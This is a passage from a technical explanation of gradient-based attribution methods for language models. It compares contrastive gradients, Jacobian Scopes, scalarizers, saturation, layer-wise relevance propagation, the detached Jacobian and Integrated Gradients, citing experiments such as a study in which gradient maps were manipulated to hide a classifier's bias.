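In their example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient × input map usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable, since "from" needs a verb ending in "-ing" after it, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking". An analyst could use "bark" as the foil to examine the role of "from".

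If the score is a norm, the analyst must subtract the foil's gradient from the target's before computing it. Suppose a token's gradient is (3, 0) for the target's logit and (0, 3) for the foil's. Both have a Euclidean norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0, but the difference between the gradients is (3, −3), which has a norm of about 4.24. For gradient × input, the order doesn't matter, because the dot product is linear.

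Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a small difference makes one sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is paired with the same sentence ending in "herself". For 12 types of pair, they wrote rules to identify the word that determines which sentence is correct, which is "teenagers" in this example. They checked how highly each method ranked that word in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar open model. Overall, the contrastive versions agreed better with the rules than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the determining word was further from the predicted word.

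This is good evidence that contrastive maps separate grammatical clues from general ones, but only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because the rules identify the word that should determine the grammar, and a model might reach the right answer through another word. Yin and Neubig also report that contrastive explanations significantly improved people's predictions of which of two tokens the model would prefer.

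A contrastive gradient measures only how each input word affects the model's preference for one token over a chosen alternative, the foil, so the scores depend on the foil. A word that supports both tokens equally gets a score of zero, even if the model would have produced neither without it.

### The whole next-token distribution

Sometimes no single token or pair of tokens is the natural thing to explain. A translator may have several good words available, and we may want to know which parts of the prompt affect the model's whole set of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution p′ is from the original p:

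KL(p ‖ p′) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p′ᵢ)

We can't use the gradient of the divergence as a score because it is zero for every token when the prompt is unchanged, where the divergence has its minimum of zero. The useful information is in the second-order term.

Let δ be a small change to one token's embedding, and let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to that embedding. The logits then change by approximately u = Jδ. Substituting the new logits into the softmax formula gives

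KL = log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(uⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ

When u is small, the first term is approximately Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ plus half the variance of the changes uⱼ, weighted by the probabilities. The two averages cancel, leaving

KL ≈ ½[Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ)²] = ½ δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding the same amount to every uᵢ does not change their variance, so a common shift in the logits again has no effect.

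In the opening example, the logits changed at rates of 3, 4 and 1. The log-probabilities change at rates of about −0.06, 0.94 and −2.06, so an explanation of the first token alone would show almost no effect. The weighted variance of the logit rates is about 0.60, because the change moves probability to the second token, mostly from the third. The variance detects this shift, but it is unsigned and does not identify which tokens gained.

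*Jacobian Scopes*, by Liu and colleagues, turns this into a practical score and compares three choices of output. Each score is the norm of the gradient of vᵀy, where y is the model's final vector and v is a fixed direction, so one backward pass is enough.

- Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of W as v. The score is therefore the gradient norm of that token's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y has the greatest effect on the probabilities. This is the leading eigenvector of Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.
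- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, so the score is the gradient norm of y's length. If the direction of y stays fixed, a longer y gives a more sharply peaked distribution.

Semantic Scope has the weakness of all single-logit scores. Temperature Scope partly shares it, because the extra coordinate described earlier changes the length of y without changing any probability. Fisher Scope does not, because adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on its matrix.

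Fisher Scope keeps only one direction of the full second-order formula. In Llama 3.2 1B, that direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity to changes in y, averaged over 1,000 passages. Using up to 256 directions improved the test results only slightly, and 256 directions require 256 times as many backward passes.

Number forecasting shows why the choice of output matters. When Liu and colleagues asked a Llama model to continue a series of two-digit numbers, it spread its probability over about 20 neighbouring values. A map for the correct value, 84, showed only which inputs raised the logit of "84". Temperature Scope showed which earlier numbers affected the model's confidence, and those numbers formed patterns similar to the most recent part of the series.

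They also ran a deletion test with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and the other dataset contains German sentences with English translations. They replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best of their scores significantly outperformed the better of two established gradient methods, a variant of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients performed clearly better for Gemma 3 4B on translation.

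Most of the gains were modest. On LAMBADA, Llama 3.2 1B had a combined drop of 1.32 with Fisher Scope, 1.28 with the gradient × input variant and 0.26 with random deletion. Temperature Scope had a clearer lead on Qwen2.5 3B, with 1.55 against 1.39. With padding tokens instead of zeros, one of the Scope scores was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations, but the differences between methods almost disappeared on Gemma 3 1B.

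Liu and colleagues find it surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope did so well, since neither uses the correct word and the test measures that word's log-probability. They conclude that the likely predictions also depend most on the tokens that move the whole distribution. Another possible explanation is that the competing methods had a disadvantage. All those that used the correct word explained its logit, not its log-probability, and this mismatch with the test may have lowered their scores. A comparison with log-probability gradients would help to distinguish the two explanations.

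### Turning a generated text into one number

A user usually wants an explanation of an answer or a summary, not of one token. A text has no gradient, so the analyst first has to turn it into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that does this a scalarizer. When the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log-probability of the original output y° given a prompt x:

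S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₖ log p(y°ₖ | y°₁, …, y°ₖ₋₁, x)

where ℓ is the number of output tokens. This number has a gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings. The formula holds the earlier output tokens fixed, so it leaves out any influence that the prompt has through them. Averaging can also hide an effect on a single word. If removing a sentence lowers the log-probability of "Houston" by 4 and leaves the other four tokens of an answer unchanged, the average falls by only 0.8.

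When a service returns only text, as many commercial ones do, the analyst can change the prompt, generate a new output and measure its similarity to the original. The paper's options include the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, the probability that another model would generate the original text from the new one, and BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal vectors. These measures work with removal but not with ordinary gradients, because a tiny change to an input embedding usually doesn't change the generated text.

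A similarity score also involves a judgement about which differences matter. In the paper's illustration, a model answers a question about Beyoncé's birthplace with "She was born and raised in Houston". When some words are removed from the context, it answers "She was born in Houston". This answers the question just as well, but the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4 because "and raised" is missing.

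Monteiro Paes and colleagues use scalarizers in MExGen, a method based on removal. It drops sentences from the context to find the ones that matter most, then divides those into phrases or words and repeats the process. It scores units either by removing them one at a time or by combining the effects of removing several.

The choice of scalarizer affected the results considerably. For the summarization model DistilBART, the rankings from different text-only scalarizers correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only at 0.43 to 0.58 with the rankings from log-probability. Each scalarizer generally did best when the deletion test measured the same number. Log-probability did well across the different tests, so the paper recommends it where it is available, with BERTScore as the closest substitute among the text-only scalarizers.

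When the scalarizer matched the test, the two main versions of MExGen outperformed PartitionSHAP, an established removal-based method, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. They also outperformed models' own importance rankings of the parts of their input. With log-probability as the scalarizer, MExGen scored about 19 for Granite 3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the XSUM dataset of news articles, while the model's own rankings scored 9.5. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3 on another news dataset, where MExGen scored up to 14.1 with a text-only scalarizer and the model's own rankings scored 13.5.

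In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared heat maps for DistilBART's summaries. Of these, 57% thought the BERTScore map explained the summary better, while 35% chose the log-probability map. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. But the participants could not see how the model produced the summaries, so their votes measure the maps' plausibility. The low correlations between the two kinds of ranking also suggest that the choice of scalarizer still matters.

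## From a tiny change to a changed word

Once we have chosen an output number, we still have to decide what kind of change to the prompt to explain. A gradient describes how the output responds to changes in an embedding that are too small to turn one token into another. Replacing "reliable" with "cheap" moves an embedding by a fixed and possibly large distance. We can use the gradient to estimate the effect, but the estimate can be badly wrong.

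### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Suppose that a token has the embedding e, and we replace it with a token whose embedding is e′. Let S(e) be the chosen output number with the rest of the prompt fixed, and let g be its gradient at e. If the slope stayed the same all the way from e to e′, the change would be exactly the dot product on the right:

S(e′) − S(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g

This first-order estimate takes very little computation. One backward pass gives g for every position in the prompt, and a dot product then gives the estimate for each token in the vocabulary. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, we can estimate the effects of 50 million replacements without running the model again.

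If e′ is the zero vector, the estimated removal effect, S(e) − S(0), is e · g, the gradient × input score. The gradient norm only limits the size of the estimate, so a token with a large gradient norm can still have an estimate of zero if the move from e to e′ is at right angles to the gradient.

To find the error, we follow the straight line from e to e′. Let φ(s) = S(e + s(e′ − e)), where s runs from 0 to 1. By Taylor's theorem, there is some point s* on the way for which

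φ(1) = φ(0) + φ′(0) + ½φ″(s*)

The term φ′(0) is the first-order estimate, so the last term is the error. If the curvature of S along the line is never more than M in absolute value, then

|error| ≤ ½M‖e′ − e‖²

Take e = (1, 2), e′ = (0, 2.5) and g = (0.4, −0.2). The estimated change is −0.5 and the squared distance is 1.25. If M is 0.2, the error is at most 0.125, so the real change lies between −0.625 and −0.375. If M is 2, the error could be as large as 1.25, so the real change lies between −1.75 and 0.75 and could be positive or negative.

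Halving the distance would halve the estimate but cut the error bound to a quarter, which is why the gradient works well for very small changes. In a prompt, however, the analyst can't make a change smaller than the distance to the nearest alternative token, which is set by training. The curvature is also usually unknown. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), which is about making language models forget unwanted knowledge, uses this expansion to relate gradients to the change in a token's log-probability after masking part of the context, but leaves out the second-order term.

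The formula also applies only when both prompts have the same number of tokens. The estimate therefore doesn't account for deleting a word, which moves all the later tokens forward by one position, or for a replacement word, which may split into more tokens than the original.

### Saturation

The estimate fails most clearly when the output has levelled off. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is the two-option version of softmax and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At x = 10, it equals about 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.000045. Based on that slope, moving x to 0 should lower the output by about 0.0005, but it actually lowers it by about 0.5, roughly a thousand times as much.

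Another standard example, used by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, its gradient is 0, although changing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

| Function | Change in x | Gradient at the start | Predicted change | Real change |
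|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 10 to 0 | 0.000045 | −0.0005 | −0.5 |
| σ(x) | 0 to 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The second row has the opposite error. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, so the gradient there predicts a rise of 2.5 in an output that can never exceed 1.

Knowing the curvature doesn't help much here. The greatest curvature of the sigmoid is about 0.096, so for a move of 10 the error bound is about 4.8, far more than the function's whole range. Using the curvature at x = 10 to improve the estimate increases the predicted fall to only about 0.003. The ReLU function has no curvature on either side of x = 1, but its slope jumps there, so the bound does not apply.

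Taking the gradient of a different output number can fix one kind of saturation. The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)]. If p is the sigmoid of x, the log-odds equal x, so their gradient is 1 everywhere and the estimate is exact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same idea to trace a model's output to its training data. The usual training loss, −log p, has almost no gradient for a token that the model predicts with confidence, even when that token states the fact the analyst wants to trace. Replacing the loss with negative log-odds restored high scores to such tokens and improved the results considerably.

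For a heat map of one prompt and one output token, this change helps less than it might seem. The chain rule gives

∇log[p/(1 − p)] = ∇log p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.999, every score becomes 1,000 times as large, but the ranking of the words stays the same. The change can alter a ranking when the analyst adds up scores for several output tokens, because the most confident predictions then have more weight. It also can't fix saturation inside the network. If an internal value has levelled off, as in the ReLU example, its slope is zero whichever output we choose. Integrated Gradients is a common remedy because its path from a baseline also covers the part where the function was still rising.

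### Identical outputs with different gradients

Saturation makes the gradient a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. Using gradients for prompts has a more fundamental problem, because the model's outputs for all possible prompts don't determine its gradients.

A vocabulary of N tokens corresponds to N points in embedding space, e₁ to e_N, and every token of every prompt sits at one of them. Assume that no two tokens share a point, and let r be less than half the distance between the closest two. Choose any vector v. When x is within r of a token's embedding eᵢ, define

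h(x) = v · (x − eᵢ) × (1 − ‖x − eᵢ‖²/r²)²

and let h(x) be 0 everywhere else. At eᵢ itself, the first factor is 0, so h is 0 for every real token. But its gradient there is v.

Adding h(xₜ) to the output number, where xₜ is the embedding of token t, keeps the output the same for every prompt but changes the gradient for token t from gₜ to gₜ + v. The token's score falls to zero if v = −gₜ, and the token dominates the heat map if v is very large. The term 5a(1 − a), which we added to the OR classifier earlier, also changed the gradient without changing the outputs, in that case for a word that was either present or absent.

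A function added to every logit cancels out in the log-probabilities. But if we add h to the logit of only one possible next token, the gradients of the log-probabilities change too, even though all the probabilities remain the same for every prompt. No experiment with real prompts could distinguish the modified model from the original, since they respond identically to every deletion and replacement. Setting an embedding to zeros might distinguish them, but only because the zero vector isn't normally a token's embedding.

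Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, built an approximate version of this inside real classifiers. They first trained versions of BERT, an older language model from Google, for several tasks. They also trained smaller networks, called facades, to give every label about the same score but to have very large gradients for a chosen part of the input, such as the first word. They then added a facade's outputs to a classifier's. They could also interleave the two networks' weights so that the result looked like a single larger model.

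The merged model matched the original's predictions on 99% of the sentences in a sentiment task and 98% of the examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage of examples in which the first word scored highest. "Gradient" means the absolute value of gradient × input.

| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | Integrated Gradients, original | Integrated Gradients, merged |
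|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 | 99.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Sentence inference | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.75 | 97.4 | 0.96 | 2.9 |

For the last task, which used biographies, Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the training data so that the classifier would rely on gender. In the original model, gendered words such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average word. Wang and colleagues then merged that model with a facade from the sentiment task that directed the gradients to common words such as "the". In the merged model, the gendered words scored 56% below the average. An auditor who relied on the gradient map could have missed the bias.

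Integrated Gradients was much harder to manipulate, but it could still be manipulated to some extent. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word as most important in 47.8% of sentences. In the inference task, the same step raised the figure only to 5.6%.

Defenders of gradients can reply that trained networks aren't arbitrary functions. Wang and colleagues describe their experiment as a worst-case stress test, and nobody trains an ordinary model to disguise its gradients. We also have some reason to expect ordinary models to be smoother than h, because training moves the embeddings in small steps along their gradients, which would work badly if the output changed wildly around each embedding. But the training loss depends only on outputs for real tokens, so it doesn't directly require the slopes to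 match the effects of replacing words. We have to test whether they match in a particular model.

Another reply is that the gradient describes the implementation. Wang and colleagues note that gradients depend on all of a model's parameters, which is one reason people consider them faithful. The merged model contains a facade, so a method for studying computation should give a different result for it than for the original model. This is a good defence if the question is about the computation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which words to change, because the answer is almost the same for both models.

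Wang and colleagues tested this in the sentiment task by repeatedly replacing the word with the largest gradient norm until the prediction changed. In the original model, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of the examples. In the merged model, a similar share, 31.4%, needed two, because the procedure usually wasted its first replacement on the first word.

### What happened when researchers kept removing words

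An earlier experiment showed that scores can be accurate for one change but misleading after several. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used gradient × input to estimate the effect of removing each word. They report that they selected the same words for removal with this estimate as when they deleted each word in turn and measured the effect, which is direct evidence for the estimate in the models they studied.

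They then removed the word with the lowest score, recalculated the scores and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When the procedure had reduced the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. A wider search shortened questions about passages to an average of 2.27 words, and the second sentence in an inference task to an average of 1.5.

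People did much worse on the tasks when given the reduced versions. On 200 questions about passages, human scores for overlap with the correct answer fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100. People who compared a reduced version with one that had random words removed showed little preference for either.

Another question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage named the practice grounds of two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest gradient score, so the procedure removed it first, and the model's confidence barely changed. Feng and colleagues argue that the low score accurately reflected a flaw in the model, which ignored the team's name.

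Other cases are harder to defend. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of one seemingly unimportant word. These scores came from deleting each word, so the problem isn't limited to gradients. A removal effect, like a gradient, applies only to the prompt it was measured on, so several small scores don't show that removing all those words together would have a small effect.

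Feng and colleagues attributed much of this to the models' overconfidence. When they trained the models to be uncertain about the reduced inputs, the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.27 words to 4.97, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. These models all predate today's large language models, so the experiment is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens now.

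### Comparisons with measured removal effects

More recent studies have compared gradients with removal in large language models, and the results are mixed. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a token's influence as the effect of removing it. They tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on summarizing news, answering questions about documents and similar tasks, using 400 examples from each dataset. To remove a word or sentence, they blocked the model's attention to it in every layer.

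Their gradient score was the L1 norm of the gradient of the output's log-probability, summed over the tokens in each source. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured the fall in log-probability. Another removed random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower the output's probability most. In both tests, the gradient score did consistently worse than their own method, which learns from removal experiments how much to rely on each part of the model's attention.

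This is good evidence that the gradient norm is a weak predictor of removal effects, but the norm was compared with a method that had learned from about 64,000 runs of the model to predict exactly what the tests measured. The norm also treats every source as supporting the output, even one that made the output less likely. A comparison with signed gradient × input would show how much of the gap comes from ignoring the sign.

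Integrated Gradients, which uses signed gradients averaged along a path, did moderately well in a different setting. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model's judgement of a moral dilemma. They trained a small module to edit the model's internal vectors halfway through the network, so that its next-token probabilities resembled those for a prompt with the suggestion added or removed. They used Integrated Gradients to score the edit at each token, then deleted the edits one at a time and measured the actual effect.

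The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added information. Each correlation used only ten edits, five with the highest scores and five chosen at random. Deliberately including the highest-scoring edits can make the agreement look better than it would be across all tokens. The test also edited internal vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of replacing words.

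Gradients and removal performed about equally well in an older model. In *PromptExp*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences, replaced the highest-scoring words with random ones and counted how often the label changed. As a control, they replaced the lowest-scoring words.

| Method | Label changed, highest-scoring words | Label changed, lowest-scoring words |
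|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, most confident output tokens | 68% | 32% |
| Integrated Gradients, evenly spaced output tokens | 55% | 36% |
| Masking, change in meaning of the output | 68% | 29% |
| Masking, change in log-probability | 60% | 37% |
| Masking, change in the output's words | 53% | 38% |

The best gradient version and the best masking method both changed the label in 68% of cases. The two gradient versions differ only in which output tokens they use and how they weight them, but their results were 13 percentage points apart. So in this test, the choice and weighting of output tokens made more difference than the choice between gradients and masking.

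These comparisons treat removal as the standard, but different ways of removing a word can give different results. *ICE* (2026), which tested seven models in six languages, found that measured faithfulness depended on the method of removal for both gradient and attention scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that deleting whole tokens can create text unlike anything in the training data. They also distinguish between letting the model recalculate its attention after the change, which includes the effect of attention shifting to other words, and holding attention fixed, which isolates the information carried by the altered words.

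*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score that compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when the information from one token is dropped. The score uses only the model's next-token probabilities, so it needs no gradient.

Another option is to test changes that a prompt writer might make. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) deleted each word of an instruction or replaced it with synonyms and related words, and kept only variants that were grammatical and reasonably close in meaning. For "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", one variant replaced "breath" with "pause". A word's score was the average change in the model's results across that word's variants and many test questions.

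They checked the method on 20 simple prompts with a known key word, such as "Say the word green". On GPT-4o mini, it ranked the key word first for 90% of them, compared with 60% for LIME, an established method that deletes random sets of words. They didn't test gradients, which aren't available for that model.

Such tests need many runs, around 90 per test question for a ten-word instruction with about nine variants per word. With an open model, the analyst could use the first-order estimate to rank the variants that keep the same number of tokens, then run those with the largest predicted effects. Running some with predictions near zero would also be sensible, in case saturation has hidden a large effect.

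## Scores that add up to the output

If importance means contribution, the scores for a prompt should account for the whole output. Completeness is the requirement that the scores sum to the difference between the output for the prompt and the output for a baseline input. In the "Dogs often" example, gradient × input gave the two words 4 and 1, which add up to the logit of 5. In a language model, the same calculation can give a sum far from the logit.

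### Why gradient × input misses the total

Adding up gradient × input over every input number gives x · ∇f(x). Let F(c) = f(cx) be the output when the whole input is multiplied by c. By the chain rule, F′(1) = x · ∇f(x), so the sum is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input is scaled up. It equals the output only if the output grows in proportion to the input.

| Function | Input | Output | Sum of gradient × input |
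|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| ab | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0 |

The first function includes a constant, 3, called a bias term. It doesn't depend on x, so the sum leaves it out. The second function, the AND classifier, grows with the square of the scale, so the sum is twice the output. The third doesn't change when we rescale its input, so F is constant and F′(1) is 0. The scores therefore sum to 0 whatever the output is. Here they are 0.384 and −0.384.

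Language models contain many functions of the third kind, such as normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size to keep the numbers in a steady range for the next layer. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated how LayerNorm, a common version, affects gradient × input. LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, and the scores below the layer add up to ε/(ε + variance) times the total above it. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the total below is about 0.001% of the total above.

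The scores for a prompt don't usually sum to exactly zero, because transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also carry an unnormalised copy of each vector past every layer. Enlarging all the embeddings therefore makes them larger relative to what the layers add, which can change the output. But the sum has no fixed relation to the logit.

Ali and colleagues found a second cause in attention, the operation that moves information between positions. Each position receives a weighted average of other positions' vectors, yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A vector therefore affects the average directly and by changing the weights. Gradient × input counts both effects, and the total of the scores below the layer differs from the total above it by a term that depends on the covariance between the match scores and the vectors. In a transformer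 that classified handwritten digits, the sums of the gradient × input scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

### Holding parts of the network fixed

To make the scores add up to the output, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants during the backward pass, which makes attention and normalisation linear. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) notes that these rules change only the gradient calculation, not the model's predictions. In the third row of the table, fixing the divisor at 5 turns the function into x₁/5. The scores become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

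The repair belongs to a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. The program starts with the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, in proportion to what each value added in the forward pass. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the rule for a linear layer as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

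where zᵢ is an input to the layer, wᵢⱼ is a weight, zⱼ is an output and R is the relevance assigned to each. They also add a small number to the divisor for stability. Suppose that two inputs add 3 and 1 to a neuron whose value is 4 and whose relevance is 2. They receive 1.5 and 0.5. If a bias adds another 1 to the neuron, they receive only 1.2 and 0.4, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.4. For this reason, the token scores sum to the logit exactly only when all the biases are zero.

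Ali and colleagues tested their repair by starting with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restoring the original words in order of score. A good ranking should raise the probability of the correct class quickly. On a set of film reviews, the area under the probability curve was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for gradient × input and 0.908 for the repaired version. Fixing only the divisors gave 0.907 and fixing only the attention weights gave 0.855, so nearly all the gain came from the divisors. The full repair had the best result on all nine datasets, including those of images and molecules.

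The repair helped because it changed how the scores divided the total between words. Completeness alone can't explain the gain, because multiplying all of a sentence's gradient × input scores by the same positive number can correct their total but leaves their ranking, and therefore the test result, unchanged.

Fixing the attention weights also has a cost, because a word gets no credit for directing attention towards another word. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced a version of LRP that assigns some relevance to the weights. Arras and colleagues describe the rule: when two values are multiplied, each receives half of the product's relevance. Suppose that an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2:

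| Method | Credit to the weight | Credit to the value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention weight held fixed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AttnLRP's equal split | 1 | 1 | 2 |

AttnLRP then sends the weight's share back through the softmax using gradient × input, which doesn't preserve the total. Arras and colleagues defend this by pointing out that softmax can have a non-zero output when all its inputs are zero, so part of the relevance belongs to something like a bias. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7b.

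Later work has made these rules easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) calculates the scores in one backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that standard software already records for backpropagation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens while a model is running. In biology, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masks highly ranked genes to test LRP against several alternatives, including random scores. Such a test is necessary because the rules don't guarantee a faithful ranking.

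### Counting the bias terms

Instead of changing the gradient, we can list what it leaves out. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* does this for networks built from linear layers and ReLU functions. If b₁, …, b_K are the network's biases, then

f(x) = x · ∇ₓf + Σₖ bₖ(∂f/∂bₖ)

The proof uses the scaling argument again. Multiplying the input and every bias by the same positive number multiplies every value in the network by that number, including the output. If we count the biases as inputs, the output therefore grows in proportion to the inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is computer rounding.

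The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which illustrated saturation earlier, has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 2, the ReLU is off and the output is 1. The identity attributes all of this output to the first bias and none to x. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether x mattered, because the output would be 0 if x were 0.

For other activation functions, the method replaces each one with its tangent at the current value and treats the tangent's constant term as an extra, "implicit" bias. The total is then exact by definition, since anything the input gradient doesn't account for counts as a bias. The FullGrad heat maps take absolute values, rescale them and add maps from different layers. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, points out that these maps no longer give the exact sum, and describes their adaptation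 to text as unknown.

### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtained a nearly exact sum for large language models without any bias terms. Many open models have no biases in their linear layers, which leaves three kinds of non-linear operation. During the gradient calculation, he holds fixed:

- the divisor in each normalisation layer
- the attention weights
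- the non-linear factor in each activation function, such as sigmoid(x) in x · sigmoid(x)

The output vector y is then a sum of one matrix–vector product per token:

y = Σₜ Jₜ⁺xₜ

Golden calls the matrices Jₜ⁺ the detached Jacobian. The logit of token c is the dot product of y with a row w_c of the output matrix, so input token t contributes w_c · Jₜ⁺xₜ to it.

Golden compared this reconstruction with the real output vector for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce the output. He then split the matrices into their strongest directions and matched these to the nearest tokens. A few directions accounted for most of each matrix, and many corresponded to sensible words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

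The matrices hold for one prompt only, so we can't use them to predict the effect of changing a word. Golden notes that the program must recalculate them for every prompt, and that they would be extremely different a short distance away in embedding space. He regards those nearby points as less relevant for language models because real inputs are isolated tokens, but a replacement token is also a real input, and the old matrices don't apply to it.

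### Exact sums with different shares

Scores that add up to the logit with an error of only 10⁻⁶ are weaker evidence than they may seem. A method that split the logit equally among the tokens would also be complete, but its scores would give no information about the prompt.

The same problem affects methods that follow the computation. In the AND classifier, f = ab, with both words present, the second word gets all the credit if we hold a fixed, and the first word gets it if we hold b fixed. Both calculations reproduce the output exactly. Golden has to make a similar choice for SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two quantities calculated from the same input. He fixes one factor and differentiates the other.

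Suppose u₁, …, u_T are any vectors that give the correct logit, so that Σₜ uₜ · xₜ = S. We can change them so that one token's score rises by 5 and another's falls by 5, and the sum will still be S. An accurate sum therefore doesn't show that each token's share is right. To justify the shares, we have to justify what the method held fixed.

Holding the attention weights and divisors fixed is reasonable if we want to know what each token added, given the values the model used. It is less suitable for judging whether a word was necessary, because deleting the word changes those values. In the normalisation example, the repaired scores were 0.6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 0.6 to 1 because x₂ enlarges the divisor.

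Arras and colleagues say that treating these quantities as fixed is a simplifying assumption. They add that plain gradients avoid such assumptions but explain the logit's derivatives rather than the logit itself.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients gets a complete set of scores without holding any part of the network fixed. It compares the input x with a baseline x̃ and follows the straight line between them:

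x(α) = x̃ + α(x − x̃), for α from 0 to 1

By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) ∂f/∂xⱼ. Integrating the rate gives the total change:

f(x) − f(x̃) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x(α)) dα

Each term of the sum is the score for one input number, which is the distance that number moves multiplied by its average gradient along the way. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points, each of which needs a backward pass. Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 points.

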